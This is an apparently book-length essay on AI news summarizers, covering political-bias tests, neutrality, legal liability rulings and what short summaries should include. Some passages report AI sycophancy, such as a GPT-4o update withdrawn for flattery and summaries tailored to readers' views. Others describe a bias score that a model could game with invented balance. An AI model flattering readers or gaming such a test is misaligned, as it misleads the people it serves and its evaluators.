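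Newspapers don't copy quite so blindly. If an editor would run the wire report 98% of the time when the finding was right and 90% when it was wrong, each extra reprint would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.09. Four reprints would raise the chance that the finding was right from 50% to 58%. This allows for David Coady's objection that dependent sources can add weight, but the four reprints together add much less than one new study would.

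The independent review shouldn't be added to the tally of studies, because it probably covers both of them and they would be counted twice. A careful review is better used in place of the tally, since the reviewers had time to judge the quality of each study and the voter doesn't.

Even "one study against one" may exaggerate the disagreement. The first study found rents 2% higher, with a range of 0% to 4%. If the landlords' study, which found no effect, had the same margin of uncertainty, its range would be −2% to 2%, and a rise of 1% would fit both. Averaging the two estimates gives 1%, with a range of about −0.4% to 2.4%. A summary that reports a clash between "rentals raise rents" and "rentals have no effect" would look balanced, but it would not tell the voter that both studies are compatible with a small effect.

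### Mirrored requests

Developers need a definition of fairness that they can test on thousands of answers. Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair are the same request written from opposing political positions, for example about Democratic and Republican health-care policies. An AI grader then checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

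In Anthropic's November 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was highlighting its neutrality while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", so the company had good reason to want such figures. But it published the prompts and grading instructions, and ranked two competitors above its own models.

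The main grader was itself a Claude model. When GPT-5 graded a sample instead, the two agreed 92% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes GPT-5 sometimes mistakenly approving a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The models' higher agreement could come from shared blind spots, and the human figure suggests that people don't fully agree on what even-handedness looks like.

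Scores have since approached the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 scores Mythos 5.1 at 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, mostly because the newer model treated the two sides more equally when asked for funny political stories or persuasive arguments. It also refused fewer requests (2.1%, down from 5.1%). In October 2026 Anthropic reported 99% for its Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That site, which is run by software, also tested two of the models on 36 prompt pairs of its own and found 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed, but even a perfect score on so few pairs would be compatible with a true rate of only 90%.

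A score of 99% is limited evidence that the rental summary is balanced. The test checks that a system writes equally good essays for and against the cap when asked, as it should. But a system that gave every tenant a persuasive case for the cap and every landlord an equally persuasive case against it would get a perfect score, and both would be left with a one-sided view.

Anthropic's second measure, whether an answer acknowledges the other side, comes closer to what the voter needs. Scores were far lower in 2025, at 46% for Opus 4.1, 35% for Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok 4 and 31% for Llama 4. But many of the prompts asked for a persuasive essay or a joke, where a missing counterargument isn't a serious fault, so these scores don't show how often summaries fail. News readers would learn more from a separate score for the prompts that ask a model to evaluate the evidence.

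The even-handedness measure could also encourage false balance. Graders look for similar strength of evidence in both answers, which is the wrong goal when one side has much better evidence. Anthropic separately asks Claude to be factually accurate on every topic, but a model could still score higher on this test by inventing a respectable case for a weak position.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

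OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Under the Model Spec, a model should by default take an objective point of view on disputed topics. It should describe significant views in terms their supporters would recognize and give more attention to those with better support. Giving better-supported views more attention directly guards against false balance, whereas treating mirrored requests equally does not.

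Users can change that default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the rules that a user may override, next to one that lets users ask for a view from anywhere on the spectrum. This seems right for someone preparing for a debate. But a summary copied from a friend's chatbot may be one-sided because the friend asked for that, and the text may not show it.

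To measure bias, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- refusing to answer without a good reason

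Bias scores run from 0 to 1. The highest were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, both older models, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of its predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on emotional ones. Angry liberal questions biased the answers more than angry conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most answers have nothing to do with politics, and what matters to a voter is the share of political answers that are biased. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. If ChatGPT's mix were similar, 0.01% of all answers could be about 0.2% of the political ones, or 2% of those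 about elections if all the bias occurred there. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counted answers and Anthropic counted conversations.

More seriously for summaries, OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because finding and choosing sources involves separate systems. Anthropic's mirrored prompts don't test the choice of articles either. A summarizer could therefore pass both tests even if it gave the voter five reprints and left out the review.

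### The full range, and what readers perceive

A third standard is that an answer should cover the views that reasonable people hold. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. The paper contrasts it with answering from whichever viewpoint the user requests, and with varying answers so that each view appears as often as it does in some population. The last approach makes sense for simulating an opinion poll but not for informing a voter. If 60% of residents favored the cap and the rest opposed it, four readers in ten would get a summary that opposed it.

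Covering the full range of views is difficult even in a long answer. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan et al., 2025) asked about 1,200 Americans whether models' answers represented their views. By its measure, the eight models covered 35% to 41% of the distinct viewpoints on average. A two-sentence summary would presumably do worse, but it can still indicate that there are more than two positions, which many summaries of political disputes don't. On the rental measure, for instance, some residents may want a looser cap or an exemption for spare rooms.

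Another approach is to let readers judge. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), about 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and Republicans became somewhat more interested in using them.

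Perceptions of slant aren't always reliable. In a 1985 experiment by Vallone, Ross and Lepper, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same news coverage of a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought it was biased against their side. But that effect can't explain why Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in the models' answers, so Westwood and colleagues' finding is fairly good evidence that the slant was real, or at least not just imagined by its opponents.

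Reducing perceived slant is a poor goal on settled questions. If most readers in one party reject a fact, a plain statement of it will look slanted to them, and a developer who wanted better ratings would have a reason to make it vague. Readers' perceptions of slant are more useful for judging wording, because readers know things that developers may not. A landlord, for instance, would immediately notice what is wrong with "Landlords dispute this".

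### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government requires the AI systems it buys to be neutral. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets out two principles for language models. The models must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". They must also be ideologically neutral, and their developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

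The first principle would produce a better rental summary, because the evidence on rents is incomplete and contradictory. The second, which requires neutrality, is harder to apply, because the order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a position associated with one side. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* reported in October 2025 that it still wasn't clear how companies could comply.

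That December, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put the two principles into their contracts. Agencies were also to obtain documents about how a model works and a way for users to report bad answers. The guidance didn't set a pass mark on any test of bias, which was probably wise because the tests measure different things.

The order covers only what agencies buy, but it may still affect what a voter reads at home, because companies often sell versions of their public models to the government.

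### Is neutrality possible?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, argues that no AI system can be truly neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality is and because bias enters through training data, algorithms and the way users interact with a system.

The rental summary gives some support to this view. It has to put one finding first, either higher rents or no effect. It has to name the subject, and "short-term rentals", "home sharing" and "unlicensed hotels" each suggest a different attitude to the cap. It also has to leave most things out, and no rule for choosing what to keep is acceptable to everyone.

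The philosopher Alan Montefiore described a father whose two children ask him to settle a dispute. If he stays out of it or helps both equally, the older and stronger child will win, so he can't both treat them equally and give them an equal chance. Likewise, a summary that gives supporters and opponents of the cap one clause each treats them equally, but it may do little for a side that couldn't afford any advertising.

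Fisher and colleagues think developers should still try to approximate neutrality. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to get closer to it. These apply to a single answer, a whole system or all the AI systems in use. For example, a model can refuse to answer, present several reasonable views or be open about its slant. A market with many differently slanted models could also be more neutral overall than any one of them.

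This reply is convincing. The impossibility argument shows that every summary has some slant, but some summaries can still be less slanted than others. The voter's original summary is plainly less neutral than a version that mentions both studies and the review. Supporters and opponents of the cap could agree on that even if they couldn't agree on a perfect version.

Not all eight techniques suit a reader with three minutes. If the summarizer refuses, the voter is left with a headline or nothing, and a variety of models helps only people who consult several. Presenting more than one reasonable view is the most useful technique, provided the summary doesn't use the number of views to indicate how strong the evidence is. On a settled question, a summarizer shouldn't be neutral between the right answer and a wrong one, which is one reason to agree with Fisher and colleagues that neutrality isn't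 always desirable.

A good test of wording is the Ideological Turing Test, which Anthropic mentions among its goals for Claude. A writer passes it by describing each side's position in terms that side would accept as its own. Supporters of the cap might accept "keeping homes available for tenants", and opponents might accept "letting owners earn money from their homes". Neither side would accept the other's usual account of its motives.

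### Telling readers what they want to hear

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, undermines balance in a way that most of these standards would not detect. If tenants get summaries that favor a rent cap and landlords get summaries that oppose it, the summaries are balanced on average. Each group will also find its own version fair, so readers may report little slant.

Models' tendency to agree with users comes partly from training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined the human ratings of answers that developers use to train models. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of a high rating. Raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one.

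In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become flattering and overly agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. That case was unusually obvious, but flattery is much harder to notice when a summary simply leads with whichever study the reader would prefer.

A reader's views can influence a summary by changing which articles the summarizer finds. "Why is the city attacking people who rent out a spare room?" will probably lead to different searches, and so different articles, than "Why are tourists taking our homes?" The summarizer could then summarize those articles faithfully and still confirm what each reader already believed. OpenAI's evaluation uses five versions of each question to detect the effect of slanted wording, but it excludes the search stage.

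The same method would work on a whole summarizer. A tester could ask about the rental cap as a tenant, as a landlord and in neutral words, with search turned on, and compare the three summaries. The summaries can differ, since a landlord may reasonably want to know how many nights a year the cap would allow, and a tenant may care more about rents. But all three should include both studies and the mixed review, and express the same confidence in the 2% figure.

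### "How should I vote?"

Some readers want a recommendation. In Anthropic's sample of 250,000 conversations, taken over one week before the midterms, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations, or roughly one in 50 of the conversations about elections. freesystems's *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* likewise found that users got information from Claude, not recommendations. But it also quotes a New York Times report from July about voters who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them out. Anthropic found that such requests are more common for ballot measures.

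A flat refusal would be safe for the company but of little use to someone with three minutes and a ballot. A plain "vote yes" would settle a question of values on the voter's behalf. The summarizer can instead make its answer conditional on what the voter cares about:

"If you mainly want lower rents, the evidence suggests the cap would help a little or not at all. If you mainly want owners to be free to rent out their homes, the cap restricts that freedom whatever happens to rents."

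A tenant and a landlord could get the same two sentences and reasonably vote in opposite ways.

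## Who is responsible when a reader believes a false summary?

Suppose the voter gets the original summary instead, believes that "multiple reports" found a 2% rise in rents, and so votes for the cap. A neighbor later explains that the reports all came from one study and that an independent review found mixed results. The voter could have checked, the company could have built a better summarizer, and the newspapers could have made it clearer that they were all printing the same story.

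The sources are responsible for their own mistakes. If the wire report had misprinted the study's figure, the news agency would be at fault, not a summarizer that copied it. But no newspaper in this case wrote that multiple reports had found anything, and the reviewers published their mixed results. The summarizer created the false impression by combining the articles, so most of the blame must lie with the reader or the company.

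### What a model can be responsible for

Saying that a summarizer "owes" its readers anything may seem odd, because a language model can't pay damages and may not be a moral agent. On most accounts, moral agents can understand reasons and act on them, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model does either.

People set standards for many things that aren't agents. An elevator must stop level with the floor. If it doesn't, nobody blames the elevator, but an inspector can establish that it failed, and the owner has to answer for it. The rule that a summarizer must not present one study as several can work the same way. The model's maker is responsible for making it meet this standard, and testers can check whether it does without deciding whether it has beliefs or can testify.

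The law often holds employers responsible for what their staff say, even though employers can't predict all of it. Makers can't predict everything their models will write either, though the comparison isn't perfect.

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer, Jake Moffatt, about 650 Canadian dollars in damages because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that idea. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page of its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page against another.

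A student in China was less successful. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes how a chatbot gave him false information about a university campus, insisted that it was right, and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim. It held that an AI system is not a legal person, so the promise did not bind the company. It also found that the company had taken enough care through its warnings and safeguards, and that the student had suffered no actual harm. Neither ruling treated the chatbot itself as able to bear responsibility. The rulings differed on whether the company had been careless and whether the user had lost anything.

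### Who can prevent the error most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the person who can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it.

Suppose a million people read the same rental summary, and the voter's numbers from the checking rule apply. The summary has a 9% chance of containing a serious error, which would lose a reader an hour if it isn't caught, and a ten-minute check has a 50% chance of catching it. The maker could have a fact-checker spend ten hours on the summary, with no better chance of catching the error.

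| Who checks | Hours spent checking | Expected loss from errors, in hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Every reader | 167,000 | 45,000 | 212,000 |
| The maker, once | 10 | 45,000 | 45,010 |

If every reader checked, the total burden would be more than twice as high as if nobody did. The maker could prevent as much harm with a single check, which would take almost no effort.

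The weak point in this argument is that chatbots write a new answer for each user. If the million summaries were all different and a person had to spend ten minutes on each, checking them would take the company as long as it takes readers. But the company can fix the system. If its engineers spent 5,000 hours training the summarizer to recognize reprints, that would be 18 seconds per reader, and later readers would benefit too. The summarizer has also already fetched the articles, so software can compare the summary with them before anyone sees it.

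Someone other than the maker can sometimes prevent the harm more easily. A proofreader at the news agency could have corrected a misprint before it reached five newspapers and every summary based on them. A reader about to spend her savings on an apartment to rent to tourists is the only one who knows how much depends on the answer. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff allowed for such cases in a 1972 paper by asking who is best placed to compare the costs of an accident with the costs of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. That may well be the reader herself when she is buying the apartment, but it is the maker when the reader is an ordinary voter who doesn't know the summarizer's error rate.

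### What readers still owe

This may seem to treat adults like children. In 1784 Immanuel Kant complained that people found it comfortable to rely on a book instead of their own understanding, and he would probably have said the same of chatbots. He urged people to think for themselves.

But an accurate summary still leaves the voter to make the important judgment, which is about values. Noticing that five articles share the same paragraphs is closer to clerical work. Kant's point is a stronger objection to a summarizer that hides evidence because readers might misunderstand it, or that tells them how to vote.

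In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. In his best-known example, a shipowner persuades himself without an inspection that his old ship is safe, and the passengers drown. A voter who accepts the rental summary seems to break Clifford's rule, but is more like a passenger, who had no way to get the hull inspected. The company is in much the same position as the shipowner, who could have ordered an inspection.

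Readers still have some responsibility, which grows with the stakes and the number of people who rely on them. If a voter posts the summary to 500 neighbors who have as much at stake as the voter, a ten-minute check becomes worth 22.5 hours in total, so the voter should make it. Readers should also take into account any specific warning they see beside a claim, and they shouldn't treat the answer to their own slanted question as neutral.

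A company is still responsible for its own carelessness when the reader was careless too. Many legal systems let a court divide the blame, for example by reducing an injured person's damages to reflect their share of the fault.

### The Munich judgment

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on whether a company can leave the checking to users (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). A publishing house and its subsidiary had brought the case against Google. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into the search box, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January, searches with that suggestion produced AI Overviews that began with "Yes".

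One AI Overview stated that a publisher was known for dubious practices, and another stated that there were signs of scams. The accusations included luring customers into subscriptions, citing phone calls that had never happened, and changing names to be harder to identify. The overviews also advised customers what to do. The accusations appear to have come from a mix-up with unrelated companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher.

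The publishers' lawyers complained on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10 a search still produced similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

#### Why the court held Google responsible

Under German case law, a search engine that only links to other people's pages usually has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule covered AI Overviews. The court disagreed and treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they answered the question in their own words and structure and, above all, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the AI system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

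The court added that the publishers couldn't have sued the linked websites over claims those sites had never made. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, the publishers might have had no remedy against anyone.

It also considered who could have prevented the error, much as Calabresi would have. Google could have compared the AI Overviews with their source pages without contacting the pages' writers, but it hadn't done so even after the complaints.

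#### "Users can check the links"

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users can follow the links and know they need to, because AI-generated information shouldn't be trusted blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but a person who makes a false statement is normally still liable for it, even if further research would expose the mistake. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, because some people read only the front page.

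The court found that the AI Overviews were complete in themselves and contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check them. It added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the benefit that Google claimed for it. This point applies to any summarizer, because a company that offers to save readers time can't consistently blame them for not checking its summaries.

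#### What the order covers

The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the accusations in AI Overviews like these. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000 or, failing that, detention of the company's managers. The publishers lost on two points. They hadn't shown that a claim about working with a debt collector was false, and another statement they objected to didn't appear in either text.

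The order protects the publishers but does nothing for people who believed the AI Overviews, such as a customer who canceled a subscription for no good reason. Because the publishers had complained, the court left open whether Google must check such texts even without a complaint.

The judgment is interim, based on sworn statements and documents rather than a full trial. Google said on June 12 that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). It says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors". The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* points out that Google didn't explain how to distinguish such errors from AI Overviews in general. No decision on the appeal seems to have appeared by early December.

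German interim cases can't reach the Federal Court of Justice, so a different case may settle the matter. Vetrugno reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that a court in Hamm came to a similar result under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to that court.

A Berlin court reached a different result four days after the Munich judgment. The owner of a perfume brand had sued over its trademarks because AI-written texts on Google named cheaper imitations of its perfumes. The court held that users see such texts as a way of finding information, not as Google's advertising. The law firm SKW Schwarz, in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), argues that the two rulings needn't conflict. The Berlin texts stayed close to the search results and linked a source for each statement, whereas the Munich texts added accusations that weren't in the results. The legal question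 in a trademark case is also different. Still, a company that wants to avoid liability in Germany has a good reason to keep its summaries faithful to their sources.

### When warnings protect the company

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court in the US state of Georgia gave much more weight to what the reader knew. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely replied that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

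The court gave three reasons, which the law professor Eric Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, had seen repeated warnings, and had established within 90 minutes that the claim was false. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

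Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports that Walters had argued that users reasonably expect facts from ChatGPT because OpenAI offers it as a research tool. That argument would be stronger if the reader had believed the answer. The only known reader didn't, so we can learn little from the ruling about readers who do.

The kind of warning the reader saw also matters. According to the think tank AEI, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link he had given it and had no information from the period when the lawsuit was filed. Those warnings gave him a reason to doubt that particular answer, which a general warning under every answer doesn't do.

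A court that gave both kinds the same weight would let companies escape responsibility easily. As Eric Goldman notes, if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing such cases. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects that disclaimers may count for less as people trust AI systems more. If most users ignore a warning, a court can hardly assume that it would make a reasonable user doubt what they read.

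#### Newer cases

In July 2026 a Delaware court refused to end a suit against Google by the activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that its AI systems invented accusations of sexual assault and other false claims about him (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The ruling doesn't decide whether Google is liable. In Minnesota, a solar company is suing over an AI Overview that it says falsely reported a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general.

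The Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, in *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), followed five such disputes in the United States and Australia. By mid-November, no court had awarded damages in any of them. Starbuck had settled an earlier case against Meta for an undisclosed sum. An Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had described as a convicted criminal dropped his plan to sue, mainly because of the cost.

Private answers make such cases harder to win. Tedone notes that in England a person has to show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if only one user saw the statement. A chatbot could give thousands of people slightly different versions of the same false story, and the victim might be able to prove only one of them.

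### Readers have weaker claims

Most of these cases concern the people an AI system described. Readers who believed a false answer are usually in a weaker position. Moffatt won because he could show how much money he had lost on a flight, and the chatbot's owner had misinformed him about its own fares. In a more serious case now before a California court, a Florida pastor alleges that bad medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

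The rental voter couldn't bring a case like either of these. A misinformed vote costs that voter no money, and nobody can show that it changed the result. The summary doesn't defame anyone either, because "landlords" is too broad a group. Even if the law allowed a claim for one wasted hour, almost nobody would go to court over it. A summary that misled a million readers could therefore do a lot of harm without giving anyone a reason to sue.

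### Would companies stop answering?

Stricter duties might lead companies to withhold useful summaries. Suppose a summary is worth 20 minutes to each reader, but its errors take away 5.4 of those minutes on average, leaving a gain of 14.6 minutes. If the company earns the equivalent of 2 minutes per summary and has to compensate readers for every error, it loses an average of 3.4 minutes per summary. Unless it can charge more, it will stop offering a service that benefits its readers.

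The Georgia court thought Walters's approach would make it impossible to operate a product like ChatGPT, however careful the developer was. The patent law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), warns that treating every output as the provider's own statement could encourage companies to restrict content too much. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court noted that Google had offered no support for this claim.

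Companies sometimes respond to criticism by saying less, as Microsoft did when its summaries disappeared for the questions NPR had reported. A company that is liable to the people it describes but not to the readers it misleads has a reason to leave out criticism in particular, including accurate warnings about real scams. A summarizer might omit that the article about job losses came from "a site run by opponents of the cap" because the site, unlike the voter, could sue.

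A duty to take reasonable care would avoid most of this. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. This is very close to the checking rule, except that the company has to count the losses of all its readers. If recognizing reprints costs 18 seconds per reader and prevents more than 18 seconds' worth of expected loss, the company should do it. If it takes every such precaution and an error still gets through, it doesn't have to pay.

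Courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does, and Eric Goldman points out that OpenAI is big enough to set that standard largely by itself. In 1932, however, Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By that logic, a summarizer's maker couldn't excuse itself by showing that its competitors also count reprints as separate reports.

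### A legal duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell propose a duty that would apply even when no one's reputation is harmed. They are concerned about "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may be small, but they argue that the errors can together degrade what a society knows. Careless speech describes the rental summary better than defamation does.

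"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" examined European human rights law and EU rules on AI, online services and defective products, and found only limited duties of truth, confined to particular sectors. The paper proposes extending such duties to the companies that provide language models, based on the standards of science, education, archives and libraries. It also relies on a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Google's autocomplete suggestions, which a Munich court later discussed and went beyond. Under the proposal, companies would have to reduce careless speech and make their models more truthful through open, democratic processes, so that the companies don't decide privately what counts as true.

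If a government could decide which summaries are false and punish them, it could also punish summaries it disliked. And a democratic process can't establish whether short-term rentals raise rents. In the United States, a law against false summaries would probably face a constitutional challenge. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and held that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false.

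These objections are strong against a duty to be right about every disputed question, but much weaker against a duty to represent sources accurately. Nobody can yet say what effect rentals have on rents, but anyone with the ten articles can check whether a summary describes them correctly. A regulator could enforce this narrower duty without taking a side on the cap or waiting for a reader to sue. For example, it could give a summarizer five copies of one report and see how often the answer refers to "multiple reports".

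## What should a summary include when space is short?

A summarizer that treats five copies as one report still has to choose what else to include. Each improvement to the rental summary has made it longer, and together they would take it from 13 words to about 80, ignoring some overlap.

For a voter who has three minutes, screen space and attention limit a summary more than time does, because most people can read 80 words in half a minute. A phone alert has room for perhaps 20 words, and a reader who meets a long answer may stop before the important part. In the Meta AI answer, for example, the doubts didn't appear until the sixth paragraph. Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. A summary should therefore include a caveat only if it would change the reader's mind more than the words it displaces.

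### The rental measure in 60 words

Take a limit of 60 words, a little less than the typical AI Overview in Pew's data. A bad summary of the ten articles might read:

"A ballot measure would cap short-term rentals. Multiple reports show that these rentals raise rents by 2%, pricing out local families. Most news coverage suggests the cap would lower the city's rents. Landlords dispute this, and a local newspaper warns that the cap would eliminate 400 jobs. Voters must decide whether affordable homes matter more than landlords' profits."

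The summary is misleading, though it looks informative and even balanced. The "multiple reports" are copies of one report, and "raise" presents a comparison between places as cause and effect. Let's suppose the line about local families comes from the opinion column. None of the articles predicted that the cap would lower rents; the summarizer got that from counting headlines. The "local newspaper" is the site run by the cap's opponents. The last sentence describes both sides as supporters of the cap would, and the summary omits the independent review.

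This version is also exactly 60 words long:

"The measure would cap short-term rentals. An independent review found mixed evidence on whether these rentals raise rents. A university study found rents 2% higher where short-term rentals were common (likely range 0% to 4%), while a study paid for by landlords found no effect. The choice also depends on how much one values keeping homes available for tenants versus letting owners earn money from them."

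The review comes first so that a reader who stops after two sentences has the most accurate short answer available. The summary keeps the study's range because 2% looks exact without it. It leaves out any weaknesses in the studies' design. It also doesn't mention that both results are consistent with a small rise in rents, though the zero in the range is at least a hint of that possibility.

Mentioning the landlords' interest takes four words ("that landlords paid for") and tells readers why they might want a second opinion. For the other study, suppose the wire report names a university but no funder. Calling it a university study is accurate, but may make it sound more disinterested than it is if a hotel chain paid for it. Adding "the articles don't name its funder" would mean cutting six words elsewhere.

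The last sentence separates the disagreement about values from the one about evidence and describes each side in words its supporters could accept, without telling the voter which side is right.

The biggest omission is the claim about 400 jobs. No independent source supports the figure, and stating it with its source would take 15 words, a quarter of the space. The summary also leaves out the explanation for why rentals might affect rents, because the study may not have tested it.

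### Making a check cheap

A better interface could reduce the need for such choices by letting readers check a claim, or learn more about it, in a few seconds. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people often accept an AI system's mistakes because they decide that checking isn't worth the effort. They tested this with mazes in which an AI suggested one of four exits and was correct 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

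In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. The largest mazes were hard to solve alone, but the highlighted route was still easy to follow, and people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. Routes written out in words ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and helped less. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

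Drawing on earlier experiments, Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. One of the rare exceptions they gave is a passage quoted from a trusted source to answer a factual question.

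#### Quoted passages

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested such passages on material close to news. They asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three popular science articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by a second AI.

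| | Seconds per judgment | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 40% | 98% |

The last two columns are approximate because they have to be calculated from each group's overall accuracy and how often it accepted the AI's answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the AI explanations served people badly when the answer was wrong. The second AI was told to justify the answer, so an explanation that argued both sides might have done better.

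Under the checking rule, passages make checking worthwhile for the rental voter. Reading them for three claims would take about 100 seconds. With the voter's usual numbers and an 80% chance of catching an error, the expected gain is 0.09 × 0.8 × 60, or 4.3 minutes. Passages from the wire reprints would also show the copying, because their wording would be identical.

Passages would not reveal that the summary left out the review. If an omission is the most likely fault and the reader has a 10% chance of catching it, the expected gain from checking falls to about half a minute, and the check is no longer worthwhile. Passages may also work less well for claims that draw on a whole article, such as "mixed evidence". For such answers, people with the full text were somewhat more accurate than people with three paragraphs, though the difference could be due to chance. These participants were also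 paid to check every answer, unlike news readers.

#### Marks on doubtful claims

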